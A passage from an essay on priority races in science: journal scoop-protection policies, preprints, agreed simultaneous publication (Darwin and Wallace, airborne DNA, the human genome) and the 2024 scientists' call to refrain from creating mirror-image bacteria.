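| Date of submission | Date of preprint | PLOS | EMBO Press and Review Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 20 December | Yes | Yes |
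| 1 May | None | Yes | No |
| 1 August | None | No | No |
| 1 August | 20 December | Only if the editors agree | No |

Under the PLOS rule, the six months end on 1 July, so a paper submitted on 1 May is protected and one submitted on 1 August is a month late. The 2018 editorial said that *PLOS Biology* might still consider late papers case by case.

The team with a preprint dated 20 December can prove that it made its result public 12 days before its rival, but no policy guarantees it a fair hearing on 1 August. Its four months of protection under the EMBO Press and Review Commons rule ended on 20 April. PLOS's current policy, *Complementary Research*, lets journals look back further than six months if the authors posted a preprint of the same version "during that timeframe", but it isn't clear whether a preprint more than seven months old would count. The team might therefore have trouble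 publishing even if its colleagues recognise its priority.

The four-month limit is also harder to meet for a paper that goes through Review Commons, because authors must submit to the journal itself within four months of posting, and peer review takes up part of that time. In 2021 authors could avoid this by waiting for the reviews before they posted a preprint, but they then had no early date. Review Commons ended that option in 2023, when it began to review only posted papers. A paper that misses the deadline might still qualify under the six-month rule at PLOS, which publishes some of the affiliated journals.

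The six months in the 2018 editorial run from the date of the rival's preprint, so most of them can pass before the paper appears in a journal. Papers on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, take a median of 169 days to reach a journal. If a rival's paper took that long and was published on 1 January, the six months would end in mid-January, and a team that learned of the result from the journal would have about two weeks left. Under the guide for editors, the period starts on the rival's publication date instead, so the team would be wise to ask the journal which date applies.

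### Little evidence on the policies themselves

PLOS has published little evidence about its policy beyond its editors' praise. The 2020 blog post called *PLOS Biology*'s experience "exemplary" and described the scooped papers as thorough and of high quality, but it didn't say how many the journal had received or accepted. Nobody appears to have published such a count for any of these journals, or to have compared the citations of protected papers with those of the papers that beat them. Simulated scientists behaved better when second place earned more credit, but nobody seems to have checked whether real scientists who know about the protection work more slowly or carefully, which is the most important question for priority races.

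Citation records suggest that the policies address a real source of the loss. In Hill and Stein's data, scooped papers get 21% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer when the comparison is within the same journal. If protection always got a scooped team into its rival's journal, and the 4% figure still held, the penalty needed to deter a breach in the two-team waiting example would fall from 0.105 to 0.02.

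Both assumptions are generous. PLOS's promise does not apply at journals that have made no such promise. The scooped papers that leading journals accepted in Hill and Stein's data were also far along in review when the rival's came out, and papers submitted months after a rival's publication may fare worse. Hill and Stein's races end in 2017, just before *PLOS Biology* changed its policy, so a better test would use newer records from the same archive to see whether scooped teams have since done better at the journals that offer protection.

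The policies can change behaviour only among scientists who know about them. In June 2022 a biologist at the Sainsbury Laboratory, a British plant-science institute, expressed surprise in a short note, *Worried about scooping?*, at how many biologists seemed not to know that scoop protection existed. This is one person's impression, and no survey seems to have measured awareness, but it is plausible because the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey were also badly informed about the penalty for coming second.

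### Whether a preprint lowers the risk or the fear

Preprints offer a different defence by giving work a public date that nobody can later dispute. Physicists have relied on this for decades. Paul Ginsparg helped to launch arXiv, a preprint server, in 1991. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in biology, asked him whether scooping had discouraged physicists from using it. According to EMBO (2021), he answered that scooping was impossible there, because physicists treat a dated posting as a claim to priority. His answer holds only if everyone in the field accepts the posting as the claim. Many biologists still regard the journal article as the milestone, so they want scoop protection as well.

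Sever, Roeder and colleagues (2019), who run or work on *bioRxiv*, surveyed more than 4,000 of its users and posted the results there. Theirs is the largest set of answers about scooping. Among respondents, 54% gave staking a claim to priority as a reason to post, and 28% believed that posting had helped them do so. Only 0.7% thought that posting had kept them out of a particular journal by giving a competitor an advantage.

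The 0.7% is reassuring for scientists who worry that a preprint will help their rivals, but it doesn't show that preprints make scooping rarer. The respondents were people who used the server and chose to answer, and the scientists most afraid of theft had presumably posted nothing.

A preprint posted on the day of submission can remove at most the 3% risk of being scooped that Hill and Stein found between submission and publication, since it can't protect a team during the months or years before it has a paper to post. Scientists who greatly overestimate the risk after submission may greatly overvalue this protection.

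Surveys give a rough idea of how much preprints affect the fear of being scooped. In a 2020 survey by ASAPbio, between 15% and 20% of respondents found scooping "very concerning", compared with almost 40% for premature media coverage. *To preprint or not to preprint* cites another 2020 finding, that authors who had never posted a preprint worried more about being scooped than those who had. Posting a preprint may have reduced the worry, or people who worried less may have been more willing to post. Nobody seems to have followed the same scientists over time to find out.

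Later surveys point the same way, with priority as an attraction of preprints and scooping as a lesser worry:

- In a 2024 survey by Ni and Waltman, the most important concerns were low reliability, sharing results before peer review and premature media coverage, according to *Effect of perceived preprint effectiveness and research intensity on posting behaviour* (2025).
- In 2025, 60% of nearly 1,500 chemists, librarians and other respondents rated staking the first claim as an extremely or very important benefit, as ACS Axial's *Five key takeaways from the 2025 ChemRxiv Community Survey* reports. The barriers it lists are confidentiality, doubts about citations and reluctance to share early drafts.
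- Among researchers in complementary medicine, 37% worried that a preprint would reduce their chance of acceptance by a journal, according to *Complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine researchers' practices and perceived barriers*.

The exception is *Awareness, Experiences, and Attitudes Toward Preprints Among Medical Academics*, in which participants mentioned fear of plagiarism or stolen ideas more often than any other barrier, but only seven times, one more than lack of knowledge about preprints. None of these surveys measured whether posting a preprint made anyone less afraid.

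### Posting faster

Preprints may also speed up the race. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 researchers, mostly in AI and human-computer interaction, where posting preprints has become normal. One remembered two very similar papers that appeared two days apart, and thought either team would have been scooped if it had not posted. A doctoral student said researchers used to spend a year on a good problem, but now had to look for "low-hanging fruit" and either do it fast or give it up.

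He was complaining about the pace of his field as a whole, and 15 interviews can't separate the effect of preprints from that of a boom in AI. Hill and Stein's model does suggest why a public date might not ease the pressure to rush. Teams race to post first instead of to publish first, but a team that posts second still loses the race. Each team therefore has as much reason as before to stop work early, and if every rival posts, none of them gains time to be careful.

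One interviewee, who works on language processing, said that authors submitting to his field's conferences could not post or tweet about a paper for two months beforehand, because reviewers were not supposed to know who had written it. The organisers recently dropped the rule. It showed that a conference can impose the same delay on every competitor, although it was not designed to weaken races.

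### Which delays a journal can protect

Scoop protection is best suited to delays that one team accepts in order to be careful, such as repeating an experiment or waiting a few months for a safety committee. In 1977, the insulin team in San Francisco would have lost about three months by waiting for a certified carrier. Under a six-month rule, a journal could not have rejected the team's paper merely because Harvard had published in the meantime, but the team would still not have been the first to clone a mammalian gene.

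No journal can protect the title of being first. This may not matter much for an ordinary protein structure, but it matters a great deal for a famous first. A guarantee that *PLOS Biology* would publish whoever came second would hardly have persuaded He Jiankui to wait. OpenAI got public credit for the Navier–Stokes proof without publishing it in a journal.

Funders can also reduce the loss. EMBO accepts preprints posted with authenticated reviewers' reports in applications to its fellowship and young investigator programmes. A scooped postdoc could therefore use the work to apply for funding before any journal had accepted it. That would reduce the damage to the postdoc's career, though again not the loss of the title.

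Protection is much less useful during an agreed pause. The bird flu pause lasted a year and three days. If a laboratory had broken it in the first month and published soon afterwards, the six months of protection would have run out before the other laboratories could restart. The deadline might even have encouraged them to break the pause too, because only a team that followed quickly would have kept its protection.

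Editors could refuse papers from the followers. *PLOS Biology*'s guide requires research to meet "all applicable standards for the ethics of experimentation", and Review Commons reserves the right to reject papers on ethical or biosecurity grounds. Editors would decide whether a voluntary pause is an applicable standard. A journal that wanted to support a pause could announce in advance that it counts as one, and start the six-month protection period on the day the pause ends. No journal appears to have done so.

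The rule at EMBO Press and Review Commons helps a team observing a pause even less. It covers only teams whose preprint came out before the rival's paper, and a team that has not run the experiment has nothing to post. Neither rule helps under a permanent ban, because a team that complies never has a paper.

### Claims that need no editor

A preprint helps a team that has finished its experiments and wants time for review and corrections. It puts a public date on the team's claim, so the team won't lose priority because of a slow referee. This is a gain for most science, and it also gets results out promptly, which rewarding priority is supposed to encourage.

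Posting a preprint to establish priority breaches any agreement to hold back an announcement. Sever and colleagues write that bioRxiv usually screens and posts a paper within 24 to 48 hours. Staff check for plagiarism and obviously unsuitable material, and then an experienced scientist checks for pseudoscience or potentially harmful content, but neither step is peer review. Authors can later mark a paper as withdrawn, but readers can still open the original, and the server removes papers only in exceptional cases, for legal reasons or biosecurity. This permanence makes the date trustworthy, but it also makes it very hard to take back a claim that should not have been made.

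Preprints also weaken editors' traditional sanction, which is refusing to publish a paper. Eleven of the 15 researchers in the computing interviews complained about the quality or strictness of peer review, and Zhou and colleagues report that this led them to post more papers and to post them earlier. One said that some famous papers had never got into a conference, "but preprints became the actual papers". In 2015 refusals by *Nature* and *Science* delayed Junjiu Huang's embryo paper by months. A preprint server could have released it in days if its screeners had let it through.

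That makes the screeners important. They would probably stop a paper that the whole field condemns, such as a report of another edited baby. They are less likely to stop one that divides scientists, as Huang's did, because they have less time than a journal editor and no referees' reports. An author they turn away can still post the paper on a personal or company website, though it may look less respectable there.

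Fouchier and Kawaoka could legally have posted their full bird flu results online, but neither did, presumably to protect their careers. Being able to bypass editors easily does not by itself end restraint when the penalties for a breach are severe. Those penalties have to come from employers, funders and colleagues, though, because a journal can no longer keep a result from the public by rejecting it.

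Review Commons and EMBO Press make it harder to withhold results because they protect only authors who first post their findings as preprints. For work that a field has asked people not to announce, the PLOS rule is better, since it protects a scooped team that has posted nothing. A sealed deposit like the Protein Data Bank's, dated but hidden until publication, would be better still, because scientists could withhold a finished result and later prove when they had it. It would also reward them for finishing early, so it would suit an agreement to delay publication but not a pause on the experiments themselves.

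## Simultaneous publication and joint announcements

Rivals can agree to share credit for being first by publishing or announcing together, which a journal's promise to a scooped team can't provide. In 2012, Chris Burge of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ben Blencowe of the University of Toronto met in an airport on their way to the same conference and discovered that both their laboratories were close to publishing a comparison of how different species cut and rejoin the RNA copied from their genes. In Grens's *Simultaneous Release*, an article in *The Scientist*, Burge describes their agreement: "we would not share our results, but we would share our publication status." He hoped for a tie, so that no student or postdoctoral researcher would be crushed. Both papers appeared in the same issue of *Science* that December.

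Burge and Blencowe had known each other for years and had overlapped as junior researchers in the same laboratory. Rivals who trust each other less may need a broker to confirm that each team has a result, set a date and hold both teams to it.

### Where an agreed tie can fail

Rivals first have to find each other, and Burge and Blencowe did so by luck. A scientist who asks around for competitors reveals what she is working on, which secretive fields like structural biology discourage. A journal editor who receives two similar papers knows about both teams, but normally has to keep each submission confidential.

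Teams that agree to publish together must each show that they have a result. Otherwise a team that is behind could claim to be finished and use the agreement to delay its rival. The teams could read each other's manuscripts, but that would let the slower team copy. A trusted third person could read both instead. A sealed, dated deposit would also help, as would a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A team that publishes the hash can keep the file secret and later prove that it had the file on that date. Neither a deposit nor a hash proves that the result is correct.

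Journals make it hard for two teams to publish on an agreed date. ASAPbio points out that rivals may prefer different journals, and that one journal may have to rush to avoid publishing second. If both teams choose the same journal, its editors may want only one of the papers, or a referee may block one at the last moment. ASAPbio recommends posting both papers as preprints at the same time, since the authors control the date.

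The teams also have to agree on whose names go on each publication. Publishing two separate papers avoids most of this problem. OpenAI offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a concurrent release, but the offer ran into trouble, partly over authorship.

### Darwin and Wallace

Charles Darwin had been working privately on natural selection for about 20 years when, in June 1858, he received a letter from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist in the Malay Archipelago. The letter contained an essay proposing the same theory, and Wallace wanted to know whether it was worth publishing, according to the Linda Hall Library. Darwin wrote in a letter, quoted in Memorial University's *Darwin & Wallace 1858*, "I never saw a more striking coincidence."

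Two of Darwin's friends, the geologist Charles Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker, brokered the joint announcement. CDU eBooks' *Darwin and Wallace papers* reprints their covering letter to the Linnean Society of London, a society of naturalists. They wrote that Darwin wanted Wallace's essay published quickly and was "strongly inclined" to withhold his own work. They had told him they were "not solely considering the relative claims to priority". According to Google Arts & Culture, however, their advice was meant to save Darwin's priority without making him look like a thief.

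The reading fell on 1 July because the society's council had arranged an extra meeting that day to replace a member who had died in June, according to the notes to Epsilon's *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*. Hooker and Lyell dated their letter 30 June. The next day members heard extracts from Darwin's unpublished manuscript, then part of a letter he had sent to the American botanist Asa Gray in September 1857, and then Wallace's essay. The Linnean Society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species to form Varieties"* (2018) gives this order.

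Darwin could prove that he had not taken the theory from Wallace because his letter to Gray was dated and either Lyell or Hooker had read his longer account in 1844. Scientists who want to share priority today need the same kind of evidence.

The arrangement was less fair to Wallace. Both men who arranged it were Darwin's friends, and Darwin had read all of Wallace's essay before they put together Darwin's contribution. Nobody asked Wallace, because a letter would have taken months to reach him. He later said he was content, though by then he could hardly have undone it. Joint publication also hurried Darwin into print after two decades of holding back, instead of giving him more time.

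### Twin papers on DNA in the air

*Shunning the scoop* (Lynggaard, Littlefair and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of a modern tie. In 2021 a group at Queen Mary University of London and another at the University of Copenhagen independently showed that they could identify zoo animals from DNA in the air. The Copenhagen group learned of the London group's preprint two days before it planned to submit its own paper. Elizabeth Clare, who led the London study, recalled that the two papers were so similar that you "could have swapped paragraphs between them and not noticed it".

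Clare had published with Kristine Bohmann, the senior author in Copenhagen, and the teams met by video call. They agreed to submit their papers and revisions on the same days, so whichever team was ready first would wait for the other. They also agreed to cite each other where appropriate and to share reporters' inquiries. To keep the studies independent, they did not read each other's revisions or reviewers' comments. When an editor suggested merging the papers, they refused because two separate findings were better evidence than one.

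Finding a journal was harder than reaching the agreement. The teams wrote jointly to two journals. One never replied, and an editor at the other read the papers but declined to send them for review. Then someone outside both teams explained the situation to *Current Biology*, which published the papers together in 2022.

Bohmann preferred simultaneous publication because the papers would support each other and each team "would get to sleep at night". As the senior author, she also felt responsible for the postdoctoral researcher whose work was at stake. But she had never heard of another such agreement, and thought this one was possible only because the London team had posted a preprint. Clare would not want journals to encourage the practice, since most studies gain little from exact duplication and the coordination slowed publication.

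An editor can also turn two papers into one. The psychologist Claire Robertson describes a case in *Two Research Teams Submitted the Same Paper to Nature*. Her team and a group of computer scientists had both used the same public data to study whether negative headlines attract more clicks. They submitted their papers to *Nature Human Behaviour* within three days of each other, and both agreed when the editors proposed combining them. Robertson thinks the joint paper was much stronger. Because the editors had both papers, neither team had to find its rival or guess whether the other really had a result.

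These accounts come from people whose ties succeeded. Teams whose talks broke down have less reason to write about it, so we can't tell from them how often such approaches work. Such ties may also be less unusual than Bohmann supposed. Orzel, in *Today in "AMO Physics Is Way More Pleasant Than Biology"*, says coordinated papers have been reasonably common in his part of physics for more than 20 years. He also quotes a journal editor, Eve Marder, who saw a trend towards joint submissions in the life sciences.

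### The genome announcement of June 2000

The race to read the human genome was much harder to settle. The Human Genome Project, an international effort funded by governments and the British charity the Wellcome Trust, was competing with Celera Genomics, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter. Talks between them collapsed in March 2000 over commercial ownership, according to the Sanger Institute (*Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership*, 2000).

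Ari Patrinos, who ran the US Department of Energy's genome programme, then held a series of meetings at his home. According to the department's newsletter in the Human Genome Project Information Archive, the meetings led to a joint announcement and an agreement to publish at the same time. On 26 June the two sides jointly announced their drafts of the genome at events in Washington and London. John Sulston, who had led the British part of the public project, recalls in *The Common Thread* (2002) his surprise at being "treated as a minor celebrity" that day.

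Neither side had finished. The public project had sequenced a little more than 85% of the genome, and Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* quotes the complaint that the point the two sides chose to call completion was "wholly arbitrary". This made the tie easier to arrange, because a draft has no natural endpoint and negotiators can set one wherever both sides will accept it. A team trying to grow a crystal or prove a theorem can't choose its endpoint this way.

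The papers caused more trouble than the ceremony. Celera and the public scientists planned to publish separately but simultaneously that autumn. Bioprocess Online (2000) reported that Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, hoped both papers would come with publicly accessible data. But Celera wanted to protect its intellectual property, and the public scientists wanted open access. In The Scientist's *Negotiating the Human Genome*, Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who advised Celera, says the Israeli–Palestinian peace talks had "nothing on" these negotiations.

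Celera published in *Science*, which accepted special terms for access to the company's data, and the public project published in *Nature*. Progress Educational Trust's *Dispute over human genome data* attributes the split to the quarrel over access. Both papers came out in the same week of February 2001, and the groups held a joint news conference. California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*, summarising a *New York Times* account, reports that each group remained "highly critical of the other's approach" at the conference. The groups therefore kept their agreement on timing, though a few months late, probably because neither gave up much by doing so, whereas open data would have meant giving away something Celera hoped to sell.

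### Releasing data within a day

Scientists in the public project had already removed much of the incentive to race each other. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put raw sequence on the internet immediately, without patenting it or reserving first use for themselves. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* reports that a few groups feared their institutions or governments would not accept the rules. By 2000 the project was promising to release all its results within 24 hours.

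Under this rule, a laboratory can't gain by withholding a DNA sequence while it works out what the genes do. Its rivals see the sequence the next day, and the public record establishes who produced it. The laboratories could accept this because their grants paid them to produce sequence, much as governments paid structural genomics groups to work through lists of proteins.

*The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the Human Genome Project, concludes that the rule of daily release was often, perhaps usually, only an aspiration. It credits earlier work on the worm *C. elegans* with showing scientists that rapid sharing could succeed.

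The rule also bound only the public side of the race with Celera. Sulston said in 2001 that the company could not have produced its version without the public data. If he was right, openness ended the race between public laboratories but gave an outside competitor a head start. Openness did not lower the stakes for the public project either, because some people had urged the American government to stop funding it on the grounds that Celera would finish first.

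Daily data release could help when the danger is careless work, because a team that can't keep its data to itself has less to gain from being a few weeks ahead. Like preprints, it is the wrong remedy when the fear is that a result will spread.

### How scientists divide credit for paired discoveries

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, Bikard (2013) used citation patterns to build a list of recent simultaneous discoveries. He reasoned that when two teams deserve credit for the same finding, later authors cite both papers together in the same brackets.

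He started with the reference lists of about 42,000 articles in 15 leading journals and looked for pairs of papers with no author in common, published at most one calendar year apart. For each pair he divided the number of articles citing both papers by the number citing at least one, and kept the pair only if the result was above 50%. Two papers with 100 citations each would need at least 67 citing articles in common. He then kept the 720 pairs that appeared side by side whenever an article cited both.

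The paired papers appeared 1.8 months apart on average, and 267 of the pairs were in the same issue of the same journal. The records don't show how many of those teams had agreed to publish together. In some cases the editors may simply have had both papers at the same time.

Bikard's list is weak evidence that scientists share credit generously when papers appear together, because he chose pairs that shared credit. A pair in which one paper has more than twice the citations of the other can't pass the 50% threshold, so the most lopsided splits are missing. The list is better suited to its original purpose, which was to study what happens to the same idea in different places.

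Bikard recounts sociologist Susan Cozzens's study of the discovery of the opiate receptor, the part of a nerve cell to which drugs like morphine attach. Scientists broadly credit four teams with the discovery, but of 510 articles that cited at least one of the four papers, 269 (53%) cited only one team.

When an author cites both teams, however, each gets a full citation, so they are not dividing a fixed number of citations. Christina Lynggaard, the first author of the Copenhagen paper, believed that publishing together had increased the impact of both airborne DNA studies. Nobody seems to have tested that belief by comparing tied papers with similar papers published alone.

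Publishing simultaneously doesn't always prevent resentment. Bikard asked ten randomly chosen discoverers to describe their work. Nine mentioned the other team's paper without prompting, and the tenth angrily claimed that his idea had been stolen. Lists of simultaneous discoveries also contain errors. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports a hand check of 80 highly cited papers that a newer method had flagged as simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 came from independent teams that acknowledged each other, while 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers.

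Such agreements may be useful more often than they used to be. Mainkar, Vankamamidi and Chandrasekhar (2021) say in *More Twins in the Scientific Literature of the 21st Century* that similar papers from different groups have appeared together more often since 2010, though the growing number of papers would produce more coincidences anyway.

### Whether a tie could protect a safety pause

No published account seems to describe a simultaneous or joint publication that protected a safety pause. The same government request delayed both bird flu papers, but they came out seven weeks apart. The scientists in the cases above were protecting credit, friendships and young colleagues' careers, and most had finished the work before they agreed on anything. A pause on experiments would need an agreement before anyone had a result.

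The waiting example gives some idea of what such an agreement could do. Suppose two teams are observing a pause, and one has a 90% chance of winning the race afterwards and the other 10%. The scoop penalty is 0.59, the value scientists expect. The table shows the penalty for breach needed to keep each team waiting if its rival waits too.

| | Race after the pause | Tie, with the credit split evenly | Tie, with full credit for both |
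|---|---|---|---|
| **Faster team** | 0.059 | 0.295 | 0 |
| **Slower team** | 0.531 | 0.295 | 0 |

If the teams split the credit, each receives 0.705, halfway between the winner's share and the loser's. The penalty needed to restrain both teams falls from 0.531 to 0.295, because the slower team no longer expects to lose. But the faster team becomes more tempted to break the pause, and it might never agree to the tie, since it expects 0.941 from a race. Two equally fast teams expect 0.705 either way, so a tie only removes the risk, which may still matter to people who worry about losing.

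If colleagues give both teams full credit for a tie, neither gains anything by breaking the pause, even if there is no penalty for doing so. So a tie's usefulness depends on how later authors cite the two papers, and the opiate receptor case seems to fall between the two columns.

A tie is also easier to accept when neither team knows who is ahead. Clare said that her team did not know how far the Danish group had got, and Bohmann thought it wrong to risk a junior colleague's work.

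To support a safety rule, the teams would have to tie their publication date to it, for instance by agreeing that neither will publish until a review committee has cleared both. The airborne DNA teams waited for each other at every stage, which suggests that colleagues can keep to such terms for a while. In 1977, an agreement like this between San Francisco and Harvard would have let both wait for a certified carrier without losing the race for the insulin gene to the other, but it would not have bound the other laboratories competing for it.

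### Many rivals, and firms that gain from being alone

A reader commenting on Hardy's *Fear of being scooped is fuelling the replication crisis in research*, an essay in *Times Higher Education*, raised the same difficulty. A tie almost always delays the faster group, and a third group may have the same answer. Bikard describes three teams that all found that one kind of immune cell helps another to remember an infection. One team's paper came out in *Nature* in February 2003, and the other two appeared back to back in *Science* that April. Both *Science* papers were already under review when the *Nature* paper came out, so editors could treat them as independent. A team that had been waiting out a pause would have had nothing under review.

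The number of agreements between pairs of teams also grows quickly. Two teams need one, four need six and ten need 45. A broker who deals with every team can avoid this, but must know who is in the race. The Bermuda meeting produced one rule for a whole field's public laboratories because their funders attended, and a laboratory that ignored the rule would have had to justify itself to its funders.

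Companies are harder to bring into joint announcements because exclusivity can be worth money to them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* explains that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery, whereas the patent system rewards only one. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876, but few people have heard of Gray. Two firms that publish on the same day may still be racing to patent the discovery.

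A tie may also be worth more to a company than to its academic partner, because the company may keep most of the attention of the people it wants to reach even after sharing the scientific credit. Bikard (2018), in *Made in academia*, examined 39 discoveries that university and company teams had made at about the same time, and found that patents were 23% less likely to cite the university's paper than the company's. He attributes the gap to inventors assuming that academic work will be less useful to them.

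Firms sometimes agree to joint announcements for the prestige. Celera shared a White House announcement with the public project, with the American president and the British prime minister praising both, and it kept control of its data. Patrinos could offer the company recognition in return for a common date, but neither he nor the public scientists could offer anything worth as much to Celera as the right to sell access.

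## The 2024 call not to create mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, when nobody was close to building a mirror-image cell, a group of biologists asked that no one build one. Some of them had hoped to be the first to do so. Unlike rivals who agree to publish together, they were giving up the discovery.

### What the authors fear

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life overwhelmingly uses one form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror-image bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed, but none is known to exist.

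The fear is that other organisms would struggle to fight mirror bacteria. Immune systems largely recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that infect bacteria and most antibiotics also depend on that shape. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of these defences. They could not rule out an organism that spreads through many ecosystems and causes "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including people. The option of deliberately weakening the bacteria did not reassure them, because an accident or a malicious person could undo the safeguards.

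A separate 299-page technical report set out the evidence for the paper, which had 38 authors. They judged that the ability to create mirror-image bacteria was probably at least a decade away. They wrote that, unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, nobody should create it and funders should say that they will not pay for attempts. They also wanted limits on a few of the last steps toward making a living mirror-image cell. They asked for no new restrictions on making mirror-image molecules for drugs and research, and wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue.

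That gives the restraint a condition for ending, as the December 2015 summit's statement on gene-edited babies did. But the condition may be very hard to meet. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by hosts of a 2026 Singapore conference on the subject, points out that some of the risks can't be confirmed without making the organisms. Indirect tests might still settle part of the question, but the request is closer to a permanent ban than to the 1974 pause on gene splicing, which lasted until scientists agreed on safety rules.

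### The scientists who changed course

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute later recalled, "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool" (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation then gave several researchers, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a grant to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the grant at $4 million, while *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) puts it at $3 million.

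Chemists at Purdue University had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but the field paid little attention. According to Glass, no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended the 2019 meeting.

The alarm came from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was not part of the project. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began paying him to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life. According to Ornes, Esvelt took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group, including Adamala and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, tried to refute the idea that mirror cells would be catastrophic. "We've all done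 our best to shoot it down," the biologist Vaughn Cooper told the *New York Times* (Zimmer 2024), adding that they had failed.

Glass said he began to feel ill as he realised where 20 years of his own work might lead. Adamala and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells. "We're not going to do it," she told Zimmer. She told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first.

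Esvelt may have looked harder for dangers partly because his grant rewarded him for finding them, while the biologists in Virginia stood to gain from a new project. The change of mind by scientists who had planned to make the bacteria is more impressive than his warning, because it went against their interests. By contrast, most of the people who asked for a halt to embryo editing in 2015 were not giving up anything they had planned to do.

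### From Asilomar to Singapore

In February 2025, participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting on gene splicing, discussed mirror life. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create it "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Conferences followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, in Manchester that September, and in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026.

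Much of this activity came from the authors themselves. They helped set up a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation support. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a Washington workshop in September 2025, 11 of the 38 authors formed the fund's advisory committee, and the fund had asked for the workshop. Wain-Hobson notes in *More tedium to call out* that "insiders" also organised the Paris, Manchester and Singapore meetings. Agreement with a warning is weaker evidence when the people who issued it convened the meeting.

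Other bodies have since acted on their own authority:

- The Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not support work aimed at creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to work out rules.
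- In July 2026 the United States included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

The American rule does not cover privately funded work, according to CITI Program, and no binding international ban exists. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. He called asking scientists not to do research specifically aimed at creating mirror life "a simple ask".

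### Useful molecules and forbidden steps

Hardly anyone publicly defends making mirror-image bacteria. In June 2026 Michael Imperiale, who had voted on the bird flu papers, and Arturo Casadevall concluded in the journal *mSphere* that producing them failed their test for acceptable research. Wain-Hobson finds this inconsistent, because both men have defended risky experiments on viruses. But their conclusion means that the opposition extends beyond people who are usually cautious.

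Scientists disagree much more about the research that would precede a living mirror-image cell, because much of it has other uses. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, so drugs made from them can last longer. The Straits Times gives the example of etelcalcetide, a treatment for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids.

The main dispute is over the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror-image version could speed up drug discovery, but Adamala and others oppose making one because they think it would bring researchers too close to creating a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has been trying to make a simplified mirror-image ribosome since 2016 and says he is still years away. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) calls mirror organisms "well beyond the reach of present-day science" and compares early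 limits on basic research to banning alternating current before anyone had electrified a city.

Zhu also opposes creating dangerous organisms. He and more than a dozen other investigators are drafting voluntary commitments not to create harmful molecules or organisms of either handedness. He also proposes treating the assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts as a checkpoint. He argues that governments would still have time after that to write rules before anyone could make a mirror cell.

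Each proposal happens to allow its author's main research to continue. Adamala's line would stop Zhu's project but let her laboratory keep building ordinary synthetic cells, while Zhu's checkpoint would let him finish the ribosome. That does not make either proposal wrong, but researchers will not easily accept a limit that restricts their work and not its proposer's.

Scientists may also have reached Zhu's checkpoint sooner than he expected. In July 2026, less than a year after his comment, Adamala's team announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that feeds, grows and divides for a few generations. Adamala hesitates to call it alive because she sees no clear line between living and non-living. It is unclear whether SpudCell passes Zhu's checkpoint, and scientists would need to agree on a definition before the next such cell appears.

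Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones. He likened the call to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later, and worried that regulators would stifle good research. Ratmir Derda of the University of Alberta pointed out in Futurism (*Unleash the Mirror Zombies*) that some living things already use mirror-image sugars and that the human body can detect them. The chemist Derek Lowe wasn't worried about current research but favoured "some tripwires for the future".

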